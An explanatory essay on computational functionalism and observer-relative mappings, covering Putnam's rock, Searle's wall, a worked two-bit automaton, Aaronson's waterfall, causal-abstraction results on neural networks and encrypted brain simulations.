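# Lookup tables and observer-relative mapping in theories of mind

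## Lookup tables, labels and the claim at issue

In the philosophy of mind, a mapping is a rule that pairs the physical states of a thing with the states of a computation or of a mind, and anyone can write one. Suppose someone prints a long list of arbitrary marks, with a key that pairs the marks, in order, with successive moments of a man's mental life over an afternoon in which he burns his hand. A reader with the key can follow the whole afternoon from the list. Hardly anyone thinks the list therefore has the man's experiences. Explaining why it doesn't is harder, because an influential theory of mind, read loosely, appears to imply that it does.

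### What the claim says

The claim at issue is only that pairing the list with a mental life does not make the list conscious. The list might still have some experience for another reason. A panpsychist, who thinks that all matter has some faint experience, can accept the claim, since on her view the ink's experience does not depend on a key. Facts about keys are not enough to show that the list has no experience at all. That would require a theory of which things have experience.

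The claim holds for brains too. A neuroscientist may write "pain" beside a pattern of firing in her notes, and her patient may well be in pain, but the word doesn't cause his pain, and he would still be in pain if she erased it. Telling him about the note could change how he feels, but only through his hearing about it and what he then expects. If something about the brain's organisation makes it conscious, labels neither add nor remove that organisation, and the question for any other system is whether it has that organisation too.

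People on opposite sides of the wider dispute agree that consciousness cannot depend on how an observer labels a system. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that consciousness depends on the metabolism and self-maintenance found in living bodies, and that being able to interpret a system as running a computation is no reason to call it conscious. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend a computational approach to consciousness against such critics, but they fully accept that consciousness cannot rest on labels, because an observer can swap one set for another without changing anything in the system.

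Bishop and Nasuto hold that every computational description ultimately depends on an observer, so computation cannot be what makes a system conscious. Ma and Kanai reply that the argument about labels doesn't establish this, because a system's causal organisation stays the same however anyone labels it.

### Computational functionalism and implementation

The list matters because of computational functionalism, the view that the right computational organisation is enough for a mind, whatever the system is made of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view its early form in the 1960s. As Bishop and Nasuto reconstruct his reasoning, the same abstract machine can run on different hardware, and the same psychological state can occur in creatures with different bodies. Putnam thought the best explanation of both facts was that abstract machines specify psychological states.

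The hardware can vary a great deal. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle's presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, collects examples from writers who liked this idea. They describe logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and pigeons trained to peck in the pattern of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. Searle thought these examples should have worried the writers more than they did.

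Functionalists hold that a program gives rise to a mind only if a physical system carries it out, a relation called implementation. Which systems have minds therefore depends partly on what counts as implementation. The loosest standard, the simple mapping account, requires only some mapping under which the system's successive states follow the order of the computation. The printed list meets this standard, with the key as its mapping, so a functionalist who accepts the account has to grant that the list has a mind. Putnam argued in 1988 that, by the same standard, every ordinary open physical system would implement every finite automaton, and Searle argued that the wall behind him would be running the Wordstar word processor.

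One way out is to give up functionalism. Another is to define implementation more strictly, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) does. It requires the correspondence between physical and computational states to hold across all the inputs and disturbances to which the computation applies, so a match with a single run, worked out afterwards, doesn't count.

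### Observer-relative and observer-independent facts

A fact is observer-relative when it holds only because someone interprets or uses a thing in a certain way. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment. If they all stopped, it would lose its value even though the paper had not changed. Ma and Kanai give the example of a coin under a betting convention, where nothing about the metal determines which side counts as "heads". Observer-relative facts are still facts, with practical consequences such as prison sentences for forgery.

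Mass, by contrast, is observer-independent. A stone has the same mass whether or not anyone describes it. Hearts, likewise, built up pressure and moved blood long before there were anatomists. Searle disagrees with Ma and Kanai about computers, but both sides use the heart as an example of something that doesn't depend on being described.

A single object usually has features of both kinds. Searle remarks that we might find chair-shaped things in nature, but that a thing functions as a chair only relative to someone who uses or regards it as one. Ma and Kanai draw a similar distinction for a transistor. Calling a certain voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate and drives the next transistor depends on the device itself. They admit that engineers also choose the voltage at which "high" begins. This is a little awkward for them, since sorting voltages into high and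 low does more than name them.

A fact can involve an observer in two ways that are easy to confuse. Sometimes an observer is needed only to state the fact. Someone has to choose a unit to state a stone's mass, for example, but switching from kilograms to pounds changes only the number, not the mass. In other cases, such as money, the thing itself depends on observers. Much of the argument about computation is over whether "this system is running that program" is more like "this stone weighs two kilograms" or "this note is worth twenty euros".

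### A machine with two bits

Many of the arguments can be tried out on a machine small enough to work through by hand. Kanai and Ma devised it as a toy case, and they do not suggest that it is conscious. It has two internal bits, x and y. At each step it receives an input bit u, and its output is the current value of x. The rule for change is:

- the new x is the old y;
- the new y is (old x XOR u), where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

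This is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. If we write x first and y second, the four states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each state has two possible inputs, so the rule gives eight transitions.

| Current state | Next state if u = 0 | Next state if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |

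Renaming the states A, B, C and D would leave the automaton unchanged, but a reader could no longer see that each state consists of two bits, each with its own rule.

If the machine starts at 00 and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, it passes through the states 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. This sequence is a trace, the sequence of states that a system passes through on a single run. The outputs along the way are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

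The run uses three of the eight transitions, one of them twice, and never enters state 11. Each of the other five transitions could lead to any of the four states, so 1,024 automata (4 to the fifth power, counting this one) would produce this same trace on these inputs.

### Three things called "lookup tables"

In the strict sense, a lookup table is a stored list that gives an output for each possible input, or each possible history of inputs, without computing the output. In discussions of consciousness, people use the term for at least three different things, and an argument against one may not work against another. Even careful writers sometimes use the term loosely. Ma and Kanai distinguish a table from a recorded trace when they set out their criteria, but later in the same paper they write of a "lookup-table replay".

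The printed afternoon is an inert list that someone labels from outside. A small version would be a page with the marks q, 7, m, k, b and a key that assigns them the values 00, 01, 10, 00, 01, which form the trace above. A different key assigns the same five marks the values 00, 00, 01, 11, 11, which form the machine's trace for the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0. Under either key, no mark on the page causes the next one.

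Kanai and Ma use the term "external simulation" for cases where an observer interprets one system's states as representing another's, as when a climate scientist reads a model's variables as pressure and temperature. A running climate model at least has states that lead to one another. An inert list on a page has only the key used to interpret it, so the argument against the list can be entirely about that key.

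A recording is a device that replays one run. Kanai and Ma's version, which they call a trace player, stores the outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and displays them in order. Its outputs match the machine's without a key, because it can put the same signals on the same wire at the same times. An observer can tell the two apart only by changing an input. If the third input is 0 instead of 1, the machine passes through 00, 01, 10, 01, 11 and its last output is 1, while the recording's is still 0.

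An argument that a recording isn't conscious therefore has to appeal to inputs that never arrived, and it isn't obvious why those should matter to what happened on the actual run. A film of a brain at work raises the same difficulty.

A responsive table gives the right output for every input history, so it is a lookup table in the strict sense. For the two-bit machine, started at 00 and given up to four inputs, such a table needs 31 entries, including one for the output before any input. The entry for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 is 0, and the entry for 1, 0, 0, 1 is 1. A fifth input would add 32 entries, more than doubling the table.

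Neither of the earlier complaints applies to this table, because it needs no key to give the right outputs and would not fail on any untried input within its range. It has the same boundary behaviour as the machine, meaning that the two would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, regardless of how they work inside. The best-known example is the philosopher Ned Block's imagined conversation machine, which stores a sensible reply for every course a conversation could take.

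Anyone who thinks that a responsive table has no mind must find the reason inside it. Kanai and Ma's reason is that nothing inside the table does what y does in the two-bit machine, unless someone has built in a part that does.

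## How a mind's states can be mapped onto almost anything

Whoever printed the list of the man's afternoon could make up the marks and the key together. In his 1988 argument, Putnam instead starts with an object nobody prepared, such as a rock, and constructs a key for it. An exact statement of the simple mapping account makes it easier to see what he proved.

### The simple mapping account

Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, states the account in two parts, one about groups and one about change:

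- Groups: the exact physical states of the system fall into groups, and a function f pairs each group with a state of the computation.
- Change: whenever the system is in a state that f pairs with m, and the computation passes from m to m′, the system next enters a state that f pairs with m′.

The clause about groups looks reasonable. A memory cell in a laptop can hold a 1 in an enormous number of slightly different electrical conditions, and engineers treat them all as the same state. If grouping disqualified a system, laptops wouldn't compute either. But the clause doesn't limit which states can be grouped, and Putnam's proof depends on being able to group states that have nothing physical in common.

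In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) argues that the account is the natural default because it adopts the mathematical theory of computation without adding any substantial assumption. The same two clauses apply to finite automata, Turing machines and programs in any language.

Neither clause mentions causes. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs what Putnam seems to have had in mind, including a requirement that being in one state must cause the system to enter the next. The printed afternoon does not meet this requirement. A rock is a better candidate, because its condition at one moment helps cause its condition at the next.

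### Putnam's proof

Putnam's proof, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, concerns finite-state automata without inputs or outputs, in which each state has exactly one successor. He claims that every ordinary open system implements every such automaton. An open system is one exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity, so rocks, walls and most other things qualify.

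Putnam assumes two physical principles. The principle of continuity is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary continuously, which Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, finds fairly natural, at least in classical physics. The principle of noncyclical behaviour is that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state (its physical condition in perfect detail) at two different times. Putnam's reason is that radiation from some natural clock always reaches the system. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out and let a system repeat itself. He accepts the principle anyway, since it would still be remarkable if every system that doesn't repeat itself implemented every automaton.

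With a rock as the object, the proof goes like this:

1. Choose a stretch of time. Putnam's runs from 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Cut it into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all the maximal states the rock is in from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7.
3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other, so over seven steps it passes through ABABABA.
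4. Define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Pair a with A, and b with B.
5. Compare the two sequences. The rock passes through abababa, just as the automaton passes through ABABABA.

Step 2 relies on the noncyclical principle. Suppose the rock were in exactly the same condition at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30. That condition would belong to both s1 and s2, and therefore to both a and b, so the rock would be in A and B at once. A printed list has a similar problem if the same mark appears twice and the key needs it to mean two things. The reader can solve this by treating the two occurrences as different marks because they are in different places. The ever-changing radiation distinguishes the rock's states as position distinguishes the marks.

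Putnam uses the odd-numbered minutes only to pick out the physical conditions that count as state a. If the rock were somehow in one of those conditions at midnight, it would be in state a at midnight. Chalmers makes this point in reply to critics who misread state a as "whatever state the rock is in during the odd-numbered minutes" and object that Putnam's states vary with time.

Putnam also argues that being in state a causes the rock to enter state b. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in state a at a given moment and knows the conditions at its boundary at that moment. From this the being can work out the rock's exact state. Given the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions, it can also work out everything the rock does afterwards. Chalmers objects that the being isn't entitled to use the later boundary conditions. This is part of his wider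 objection that the rock merely happens to follow the automaton on this occasion.

The same method works for any inputless automaton, however many states it has and however long it runs. Someone lists the sequence of states the automaton passes through, assigns each step its own interval of time, and joins with "or" all the intervals that belong to the same state. The intervals could be milliseconds long. If a man's afternoon were the run of a very large automaton of this kind, a rock could match it within the same afternoon, provided someone divided the time finely enough.

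### The two-bit machine on five marks

The two-bit machine shows how little the recipe requires. Started at 00 and given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, it passed through 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. Take any five successive physical states and call them p0 to p4. They might be the printed marks q, 7, m, k, b, read in order, or the states of a wall at five successive seconds. Putnam's method gives these definitions:

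- 00 is "p0 or p3";
- 01 is "p1 or p4";
- 10 is "p2".

The two-bit machine has inputs and Putnam's automata don't, but the difference doesn't matter on this run. The machine visited 00 twice and received a 1 before leaving each time, so every state it left always had the same successor. The run therefore follows an inputless cycle from 00 to 01 to 10 and back to 00.

| Physical change | State paired with the first | Successor in the cycle | State paired with the second |
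|---|---|---|---|
| p0 to p1 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| p1 to p2 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| p2 to p3 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| p3 to p4 | 00 | 01 | 01 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the marks satisfy the clause about change. They also satisfy the clause about groups, since each of the five marks belongs to exactly one group and each group has its own machine state. Nothing follows p4, so there is no fifth change to check. Continuing the run round the cycle would mean adding a sixth mark and writing 10 as "p2 or p5".

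State 11 has no mark, because the machine never entered it. This could be a problem, since Shagrir says a mapping has to cover the whole program, even though it may ignore most of what happens in the physical object. The easy remedy is to pair 11 with a condition that never occurred, such as a mark z that nobody printed. The clause about change concerns what happens whenever the system is in a given state, and since z was never on the page, nothing there violates the clause. Chalmers thinks this is cheating, because he takes "whenever" to cover what would have happened as well as what did.

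### Adding inputs and outputs

The simple recipe fails on the machine's other run, in which the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0 took it through the states 00, 00, 01, 11, 11. For this run, 00 is "p0 or p1". But p0 leads to another 00 state and p1 leads to 01, so 00 has two different successors. In the machine, the input determines which one follows, so the marks need something to stand for inputs as well.

In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz extends Putnam's method to inputs by applying it to the boundary of the system. The conditions at a rock's surface never repeat exactly either, so one can group them in the same way and call some "input 0" and others "input 1". On the printed page, the patch of margin beside each mark can serve as the input. If the patches beside p0 to p3 are labelled 0, 1, 1, 0, the marks follow the machine's full rule on this run, including its inputs.

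Putnam himself was more cautious. He held that we can't label inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, and that a system must have roughly the right inputs and outputs to implement an automaton that uses them. He therefore claimed that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour, whatever goes on inside. He did not claim that a rock implements an automaton that answers questions.

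Chalmers illustrates how strange this is with two automata that both output 0 for every number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the answer. If Putnam is right, a simple device that only ever outputs 0 is also testing for primes. Putnam concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had thought that what happens between input and output also mattered.

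Shagrir explains why the theorem can have these two different results. If anything that plays the formal role of an input counts as one, inputs are as easy to label as inner states, and nearly every object implements every finite automaton. If inputs and outputs must be particular physical or biological things, such as light on a retina or movements of a mouth, a rock differs from a brain only in its inputs and outputs. Both results are awkward for a functionalist who expected inner organisation to distinguish a brain from a rock.

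### Hinckfuss's pail and Searle's wall

The idea is older than Putnam's proof. In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss pointed out that a bucket of water sitting in the sun could count as having the functional organisation of a human being, given a suitable way of classifying its states. William Lycan, who published the example in 1981, took it to make the weaker claim that the water might by chance come to have a human's organisation for a while. That is very improbable if the classification has to be natural, and it doesn't show that any actual bucket has the organisation.

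In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle claims that his wall is running Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Shagrir calls Searle's reasoning loose. Searle also claims that every object is a digital computer under some description, but he doesn't say whether he means a machine that can run any program or a machine that runs at least one program, which are very different claims. He gives no proof that the pattern in the wall exists.

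*Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* reports a talk in which the philosopher Mark Sprevak introduced the example of the wall. A wall contains so many atoms, interacting in so many ways, that some pattern among them quite likely matches the activity of an ordinary computer running a word processor. Sprevak then presented Putnam's argument, which follows an object's path through the space of all its possible total states. If the observer can group those states freely, Putnam's method constructs a match, so the argument doesn't depend on one being likely.

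Putnam's theorem therefore assumes much less about the object than Searle's argument does. Searle needs a wall complex enough to contain the right pattern among its parts, whereas Putnam's theorem applies to any object, even a pebble, that never returns to exactly the same state, regardless of how its parts are arranged.

But the theorem only pairs whole states of the rock with whole states of the automaton. In the worked example, the mark p2 as a whole stands for 10, and no part of it stands separately for x being 1 or y being 0. A real word processor keeps its text, cursor and settings in different places, and Putnam's method does not match these to separate parts of the rock.

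Jack Copeland filled this gap in 1996 with a proof of what he called "Searle's Theorem", which applies to any object with enough distinguishable parts. As Scheutz describes the construction, one runs Wordstar on a real computer and records what every register (a small store in the processor) holds at each step. One then picks regions of the wall to stand for the registers and successive intervals of time to stand for the steps, and labels each region in each interval with what the matching register held at that step. For the two-bit machine, two bricks would be enough. Over five seconds, the left brick gets the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 for x, and the right brick gets 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 for y. Copeland took the proof as a reason to tighten the definition of computing, not as evidence that walls run word processors.

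Curtis-Trudel gives an even more general argument. We can sort the rock's states into as many groups as the computation has states and pair each group with one of the computation's states. We then say that one group "leads to" another wherever the computation has a transition between their partners. The groups now have exactly the structure of the computation, and the only physical requirement is that the rock has enough states. Logicians call this technique Push-Through. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a similar point against Bertrand Russell, arguing that if we know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among a set of things, we know little more than how many things there are. Copeland saw his own theorem as a variant of Newman's point.

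However, Push-Through alone doesn't quite satisfy the simple mapping account. The relation it defines might take p0 to p3, while the page goes from p0 to p1. The clause about change concerns the state the system actually enters next, so the pairing has to follow the real order of events. Putnam's pairing does, because he assigns the intervals in the order they occur.

### The dilemma for functionalism

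A functionalist who accepts the simple mapping account has to grant the rock a mind, just as with the printed list. They also have to grant it many other minds, since different groupings of its states give different automata. The same rock would experience both the man's painful afternoon and the afternoon in which he never touched the stove. Shagrir notes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that, on this view, a system that implements several complex automata at once might have several minds at once. If this is absurd, then either implementing the right automaton isn't enough for a mind, or a mapping isn't enough to implement that automaton.

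Schweizer sets out the argument as five premises about Hinckfuss's bucket:

1. The bucket of water has no mind.
2. Implementing the right formal architecture is fundamental to what makes the human brain a cognitive system.
3. For the sake of argument, the right architecture is an advanced version of Jerry Fodor's "language of thought", in which thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head.
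4. A mapping exists between the bucket and this architecture, so the bucket implements it.
5. Anything that implements the right architecture thereby has a mind.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 together imply that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts premise 1.

Someone could give up premise 1, which Chalmers describes as accepting an extreme form of panpsychism. This goes well beyond the usual kind, because they would have to accept that the water has pains, childhood memories and opinions all at the same time.

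Putnam and Searle reject premise 5, and with it computational functionalism. Bishop and Nasuto also reject computational functionalism, and Bishop has built a separate reductio on the mapping result. Schweizer rejects premise 5 too, but he keeps both the simple mapping account and a computational approach to the mind. He points out that chemistry, biology and geology have no comparable rule by which a single abstract condition makes matter into something of the relevant kind, such as a collection of cells into a brain. On his view, a computational theory should start from abilities that need explaining, such as using language, planning and learning new tasks. The bucket has none of these abilities, so it doesn't matter that a mapping exists.

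This works better for intelligence than for experience. A man lying still with a burnt hand may be in great pain while showing few of the abilities on Schweizer's list, and we would still want to know what about him makes him hurt. Schweizer would probably object to the question in that form, since he denies that having a mind is an intrinsic property of a physical system.

Curtis-Trudel tries to keep the mappings without making computation trivial. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. Counting is still meaningful because the context settles what we are counting. He argues that a claim that a system runs a certain program can likewise be substantial once the context settles how to label the system's states. This may be enough for computer science, but it is less help to someone who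 holds that a computation produces pain, because whether a person is in pain doesn't depend on which labels suit the context.

Most defenders of functionalism, including Chalmers as well as Kanai and Ma, reject premise 4. They have a reason that has nothing to do with minds, which is that the simple mapping account also undermines ordinary explanations in computing. Curtis-Trudel's example is a laptop that sorts lists slowly. We would normally explain this by saying that it uses selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, and that it would be faster with mergesort. But if every mapping counts, this explanation fails, because the laptop is already running mergesort, along with every other sorting method. Schweizer replies that nobody in electrical engineering thinks the simple mapping account threatens their work.

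The dilemma alone leaves open whether to give up premise 4 or premise 5. An opponent who wants to refute functionalism must also show that no stricter definition of implementation would exclude the bucket but keep the brain, while a defender who wants to rescue it must produce such a definition. Curtis-Trudel lists proposals based on counterfactuals, causes, mechanisms, representation, information, natural groupings of states and practical purposes, and finds none clearly best.

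## How much of the work the mapping does

A functionalist who rejects premise 4 has to say what is wrong with the mapping from the bucket to a mind. A common reply is that whoever wrote the key, not the bucket, did all the computing.

### What the key contributes

The two-bit run is small enough to check this by counting. Its trace, 00, 01, 10, 00, 01, has five states of two bits each, or ten bits in total. The printed marks q, 7, m, k, b are all different, so a key can pair each of them with any of the four states. That allows 4⁵, or 1,024, keys, and each one turns the page into a different sequence of states. (1,024 automata also fit the trace, but that is a coincidence.) Picking one key out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so all ten bits of the trace come from the key, and someone who has only the page cannot rule out any sequence of five states.

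The page supplies only five distinguishable marks in an order, and any other five would serve as well.

Only 64 of the 1,024 keys make the marks follow the machine's rule, one for each combination of the four starting states and the sixteen possible sequences of four inputs. The other 960 give sequences the machine could never produce. To find the key for the start 00 and the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the writer has to work out the run, copy it from someone or something that has already worked it out, or guess. Copeland's labelling of the wall relies on copying a real computer. A guess has one chance in 1,024 of being right here, and no realistic chance when the key has to cover a man's afternoon.

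The writer could replace the list with an instruction to run the machine on those inputs and pair the marks with its states in order. For a large machine, the instruction would be far shorter than the list. But then the reader has to do the computing, and the marks only help him keep count of the steps.

The key for a two-bit machine built from real components is very different. It might assign 1 to x when the left wire's voltage is high, and 1 to y when the right wire's voltage is high. Those two rules cover every step of every run, and the reader gets the ten bits by measuring the wires.

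### Aaronson's waterfall

Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes a similar argument about computing effort. He begins with a waterfall, whose physics takes each initial state to a final state. If the laws of physics are reversible, different initial states lead to different final ones. Someone who labels these states freely, as Putnam did with the rock, can then describe the waterfall as carrying out any reordering of a list of numbers, and that reordering might represent a chess-playing program.

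But someone who wanted to use the waterfall to play chess would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water and for reading a good move off the final state. Complexity theorists call such a procedure a reduction. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any reduction from chess to waterfalls would solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good program that never consults it and needs similar time and memory.

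In "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity", Scott Aaronson conjectures that access to a waterfall would not help a program play chess. He has no proof, and the conjecture assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states. An unreasonable notation could have the chess move hidden in it, just as factoring large numbers would be trivial if every number were already written as a product of primes.

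In complexity theory, a reduction that is meant to translate one problem into another can end up solving the first problem itself. Theorists count a problem among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) if all the others reduce to it. But if the reduction may itself use polynomial time, it can ignore the target problem and solve the original one directly, so every problem counts as hardest. Theorists usually prevent this by allowing the reduction far less memory. Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's is meaningful only if the equivalence can be shown with methods too weak to solve either problem.

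This suggests a test for any proposed mapping: whether access to the object makes the decoder easier to run. A chess computer passes because reading a move off its screen takes much less work than finding the move. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, the waterfall fails, since access to it does not make the move easier to find.

In *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, David Manheim applies the same reasoning to the three objects in the title, the last of which is a bag of popcorn that the writer Mike Johnson had used as an example. He points out that any computation that can be mapped to a rock can also be mapped to a list of consecutive integers, by pairing step N with the number N. Unlike a mapping between two working computers, a mapping to the integers can't be much simpler than the computation itself. Manheim adds that a mapping for every possible program would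 require solving the halting problem, which means determining for any program whether it ever stops. This doesn't help his case much, because the dispute is about minds that exist for a limited time, and one commenter asked him why it isn't enough to consider the tractable programs.

A more serious objection, also from the comments, is that the key does nothing to the popcorn. The popcorn moves the same way whether or not anyone writes a key, and the simple mapping account requires only that a mapping exist mathematically. Manheim replies that the computing happened when someone constructed the mapping, and that doing it earlier doesn't move it to the popcorn, just as the delay in his nerves doesn't mean that his fingers think. This is a good answer to someone who has produced a key and claims that a rock computes, but it doesn't refute the simple mapping account, because nobody has ever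 constructed most of the mappings that account allows.

Another commenter proposed a measure that needs no key-writer. It uses a record of one second of a meditator's nervous system and a record of one second of sand blowing in a storm. The measure is the length of the shortest program that prints the nervous-system record when given the sand record, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints it with no help. A ratio near 1 means that the sand contributes almost nothing, and a ratio near 0 means that it supplies almost everything. The ratio is a fact about the two records, even if nobody ever finds the programs.

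The commenter still worried that a person has to choose how to turn sand or neurons into strings of digits. A low score also can't be enough for a mind, because a stored copy of the meditator's record would score close to 0.

### Alignment maps for neural networks

Machine learning researchers have measured how much a powerful mapping can do. Some of them use a method called causal abstraction to try to discover which algorithm a trained neural network uses. They write down a candidate algorithm and look for a map between its variables and the network's internal activations. Then they test the map with interventions, setting part of the network to a chosen value and letting it run from there. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count the network as implementing the algorithm. This standard is much stricter than Putnam's because the match has to hold when someone interferes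 with the system.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this standard is still too weak if the map can be of any kind. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer of the network loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output;
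- the network has enough room, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network already solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, under interventions that use values the network could produce. Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, and the evidence about those networks is experimental.

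The main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models were given sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and had to fill in the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. In each intervention, Sutter and colleagues ran a model on two sentences, took the activations that supposedly held this variable in one run, and put them into the other. If the two sentences differed in whether the giver was named first or second, the model should now name the other person. They trained maps of increasing complexity on a million such interventions and scored them on held-out sentences.

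Only the two larger models learned the task. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, however, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before training, when their parameters were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map gave near-perfect scores from the first step on. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

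In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one each network used. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". One algorithm works out the values of "A and B" and "B and C", and the other works out the values of "B" and "A or C". When the network had learned the first algorithm, a linear map scored perfectly for that algorithm and about 75% for the second. A non-linear map almost entirely removed the difference.

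So a sufficiently powerful map can supply an algorithm that the network doesn't use, apparently because an untrained network still carries the information in the sentence and the map can do the remaining computation. Sutter and colleagues found support for this explanation when they tested the maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. They could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained network, but they could still align it perfectly with the fully trained one. The key for the five marks has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover a sixth.

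These results have limits. One of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model did not align even with a complex map, which the researchers attributed to poor training of the map. They also describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

### An encrypted simulation

Aaronson calls his conjecture a "perfectly observer-independent" way to express the intuition that waterfalls have nothing to do with chess. It may well be, if the question is what waterfalls are useful for. Whether it helps with consciousness is less clear, because a decoder that takes little computation helps only the person reading the system. A man with a burnt hand is in pain however hard it would be to detect the pain from his neurons. Aaronson doesn't claim that efficiency produces experience. In the same paper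 he discusses the suggestion that a compact program might be sentient when an enormous table with the same behaviour was not, and says he is reluctant to take a position.

Encryption can separate how hard a system is to decode from what goes on inside it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. The person running the computer sees only scrambled values, but someone with the key can unscramble the result.

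The two-bit machine allows a simple imitation. Suppose someone takes the run from 00 with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and secretly flips x at the start and the first three inputs. The machine now starts at 10, receives 0, 1, 0, 1, and by its ordinary rule passes through 10, 01, 11, 11, 10. A person who knows which bits were flipped can work out what to flip back at each step and recover 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. Anyone else cannot tell which of the 64 possible runs was scrambled.

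Here the secret list of flips determines which run the reader recovers, much as the key did for the five marks. But unlike the page, the box contains two working parts that affect each other by the machine's rule. The number of bits in the key doesn't measure this difference.

A practical encryption scheme can use one key of fixed length for a computation of any length. A key of a few thousand bits is much too short to record what happens in a man's brain in an afternoon. If someone ran an encrypted simulation of his brain, each logical step would have a matching step on encrypted values, and later steps would depend on earlier ones as before. Decrypting a result with the key would take far less computation than running the simulation again. Decoding it without the key would take an impractical amount of time, assuming that the encryption is as secure as cryptographers believe, which nobody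 has proved. Whether the computer passes the test of easier decoding therefore depends on whether the reader has the key.

Aaronson raised the case of an encrypted brain in a talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, which he described as "for entertainment purposes only". The blogger jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, turns it into a serious argument that such a simulation would be conscious even with no key anywhere:

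1. Assume that an ordinary computer running a simulated brain can be conscious.
2. Encrypt the simulation and keep the key beside the computer. This adds a layer of software much like a virtual machine. If a company encrypted its simulated workers and later decrypted their work, it would be strange to say that no consciousness had gone into the work.
3. Move the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year off. It is hard to believe that consciousness stops at some particular centimetre.
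4. Destroy the key. An event a light-year away, which the simulated person has no means of detecting, should make no difference to their experience.

Someone who thinks only living bodies are conscious will reject the first step. A functionalist might reject the second by holding that encryption disrupts the organisation that matters, but would then have to say which part of that organisation is missing. Rejecting either of the last two makes a person's experience depend on where a distant object is, or on whether it still exists.

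Jessicata then argues that the encrypted person would know things about their own experience that nobody could efficiently work out from a complete physical description of the universe. She concludes that either some facts about minds can't be efficiently derived from reality, or reality has more computing power or information than physics does. J Bostock, commenting on her essay, is less sure that the mind would be that hard to find. Bostock reasons that encryption only maps one set of states reversibly onto another, so an observer who could build a causal model of the unencrypted brain might build the same model of the encrypted one. Jessicata replies that searching for the right abstractions would probably be intractable too.

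If her four steps are right, the difficulty of decoding a system can't settle whether it is conscious. That difficulty is still a good reason not to treat a decoding key as evidence about a rock, because a key of that sort exists for any rock. To explain why the rock lacks the computation, a functionalist needs a condition that applies to the rock itself.

### Tomasik's alternative

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, accepts that a rock can be interpreted as a mind. Manheim reports that an earlier attempt to refute the idea by applying it to a single electron did not persuade Tomasik. He gives simple interpretations more weight and strained ones very little. Interpreting a rock as a mind takes an enormous, contrived mapping, while interpreting a brain as one is fairly natural, so he would give the rock's supposed suffering a tiny weight, perhaps small enough to ignore.

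He can do this because he doesn't think there is a further fact about whether the rock is really conscious. In his view, "conscious" is a category like "table". If people eat off a flat rock at a picnic, and we know its shape and how they are using it, we have nothing left to discover about whether it is a table. We only have to decide whether to call it one. He treats the question of which physical processes count as suffering the same way, and thinks it is partly a moral choice about what to care about.

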